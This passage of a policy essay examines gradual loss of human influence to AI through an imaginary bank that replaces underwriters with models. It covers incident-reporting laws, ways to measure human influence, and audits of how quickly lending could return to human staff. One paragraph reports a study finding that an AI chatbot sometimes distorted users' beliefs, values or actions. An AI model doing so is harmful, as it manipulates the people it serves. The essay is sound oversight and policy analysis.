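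The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the reporting threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also covered certain lesser events, such as a model acting without a user's request, if they provided clear evidence of a greater risk of harm on that scale. Later amendments brought the Act's definitions close to California's. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally gives them 15 days.

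A slow loss of human influence would not meet either definition. It could happen without injuring anyone or destroying property, and the harm would not arise from a single incident. The models would still follow instructions, so nobody would have lost control of them in the sense the laws use. Moreover, the laws apply to developers, but a bank decides whether to stop training underwriters, and the developer may never hear of it.

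DORA does bind the bank, and its definition of an incident is broader. It includes a series of linked events, and it covers harm to data integrity or to the bank's services as well as loss of availability. Shelby's miscalibrated loan model might therefore qualify, if anyone noticed it. But the definition covers only events the bank did not plan, so it excludes a decision by managers to close the underwriting department.

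A legislature could broaden the definition of an incident to cover gradual change. For example, it might require a report when a bank's staff fail a test of lending without AI, just as a clinic could set a minimum for unassisted detection. Regular reporting seems better, because a gradual change has no natural date on which to report it.

Some evidence suggests that regular reporting can change behaviour. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites research on a British rule that made listed companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions. Those companies then cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Emissions are easier to count than human influence, but the companies cut them even though the rule didn't require it.

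Companies voluntarily report little about AI risks. Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest, 32 per cent acknowledged none. Almost no company mentioned the risk that AI will concentrate power in the hands of those who control it, though experts had rated this among the most severe. Gradual disempowerment is a different risk, since people could lose influence without any particular group gaining it. A company may also know about a risk and say nothing in public. Even so, firms probably won't volunteer any time soon that their staff can no longer do the work.

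### How to measure human influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of legislation. Each measure has a problem that is easier to see in the example of a bank.

AI's share of GDP would be separate from the shares that go to labour and to other capital. Suppose a bank employs 200 underwriters at £60,000 each, or £12 million a year, and replaces them all with a model that costs £1 million. AI now does all the work for a twelfth of what the underwriters cost, and the other £11 million goes to shareholders or into cheaper loans. If competition keeps AI cheap, its measured share of the economy could stay small while it replaced most human work. Labour's share would be a better measure of the change, though it wouldn't indicate who was making the decisions.

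The proportion of decisions made mainly by AI is a more relevant measure. The British survey that DIGIT describes is a rough attempt to measure something similar. Of the firms that answered in full, 80 per cent used AI agents to support decisions and 46 per cent let them carry out actions within set rules. Only 2 per cent then had agents that could start and complete actions with limited human involvement. No more than 9 per cent expected to use agents within a year for sensitive work such as starting payments or approving outcomes for customers.

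On these figures, people in British finance still control most of what matters. But the survey counts firms rather than decisions, and it can't detect staff who approve every recommendation without reading it. A regulator could test for this by adding deliberately bad recommendations to the queue and counting how many the staff reject.

Kulveit and colleagues would track the complexity of legislation because complex laws are harder for citizens and politicians to understand without help. Tax codes were enormous long before language models existed, so a rise in complexity would not by itself suggest that AI was the cause. A better sign would be legislators who could no longer explain a bill they had voted for unless they asked a model.

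*Who's in Charge?* provides some of the few direct measurements of something close to disempowerment. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might be distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, with higher rates in personal matters such as relationships. The rate increased over the period studied, and users rated such conversations more highly than others. These findings concern individuals, however, and a loan officer whose own use of a chatbot is healthy could still have no say in lending.

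### One bank, two audits

A few years later, the same imaginary bank receives 5,000 loan applications a day, and a rented model decides nearly all of them. A second AI provider is on standby. The bank has kept 40 of its 200 underwriters, who can each decide 25 applications a day, for a total of 1,000. Under its impact tolerance, the bank must decide the 1,000 most urgent applications every day, such as those from people about to lose a house purchase, but can leave the rest for up to three days.

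The first audit is for continuity. If the main provider fails, the bank switches to the second, and few customers notice. If both fail, the underwriters take the urgent applications and the others pile up at 4,000 a day. Either model could clear a three-day backlog of 12,000 overnight once it was working again. The bank passes, provided the underwriters can do the work.

Then the bank proposes to replace the underwriters with a third provider on standby. The underwriters cost £2.4 million a year, at £60,000 each, while the provider might cost £300,000. If the auditor accepts that the three providers are independent, the bank still passes and saves £2.1 million.

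The second audit is for human influence, and it treats the same requirements rather differently.

| Requirement | Serves continuity? | Serves human influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Failover to another model | Yes | No, and it makes underwriters easier to dismiss |
| A limit on downtime | Yes | No |
| A limit on wrong decisions | Yes | Only a little, because better decisions give nobody more say |
| A map of AI dependencies | Yes | Only if it also records who could do each job without AI |
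| A staffed and exercised human path | Yes | Yes |
| An exit plan to another AI supplier | Yes | Only against the present supplier |
| An exit plan back to the bank's own staff | Yes | Yes |
| A person who can review and change a decision | Rarely | Yes |

The last requirement comes from outside the resilience rules. British and European data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention in significant decisions that a machine makes alone. The EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of credit scoring, though Shelby reports that this has slipped to December 2027. These laws do more for an applicant's influence than any tolerance for downtime. But they depend on the reviewer, and someone who has never decided a loan without the model's score is likely to confirm the model's result. The resilience rules could help if they made banks give reviewers regular practice at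 deciding loans without the score.

Exit plans differ most in how long they take. Moving to another AI supplier might take the bank two months. Going back to human lending would take 200 underwriters, and the bank has 40. Suppose a newcomer needs two years of training and each experienced underwriter can train two at a time. Ignoring retirements, the number of underwriters would triple every two years. Starting from 40, the bank would have 120 after two years and 360 after four, so it could return to human lending in about four years. Starting from 4, it would have 108 after six years and 324 after eight, so it would need about eight years. Cutting the staff from 40 to 4 would save a little over £2 million a year but double the time needed to return to human lending. With no underwriters left, the bank would have to hire from its competitors, which might have none either.

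A supervisor could turn this into a second impact tolerance that limits how long a bank may need to take a service back from AI. With a five-year limit, the bank would pass if it had 40 underwriters and fail if it had 4. Unlike a limit on downtime, this one would get harder to meet as staff left, even if every model worked perfectly, and a bank couldn't meet it by adding another provider.

The bank in this example handles about 1.25 million applications a year, so keeping 40 underwriters adds only about £2 to each. But a competitor without them could undercut it by that amount, and one bank has little reason to pay for a reserve that mostly benefits the public. The supervisor would therefore have to set the limit for every lender. It would also have to decide which services justify the cost, since people may be content to leave some tasks, such as sorting the bank's post, to AI permanently.

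Passing would mean only that a bank could still change course, so the second audit should also record who can decide to do so. In this bank only the board can, and neither the underwriters nor the applicants can put the question on its agenda.
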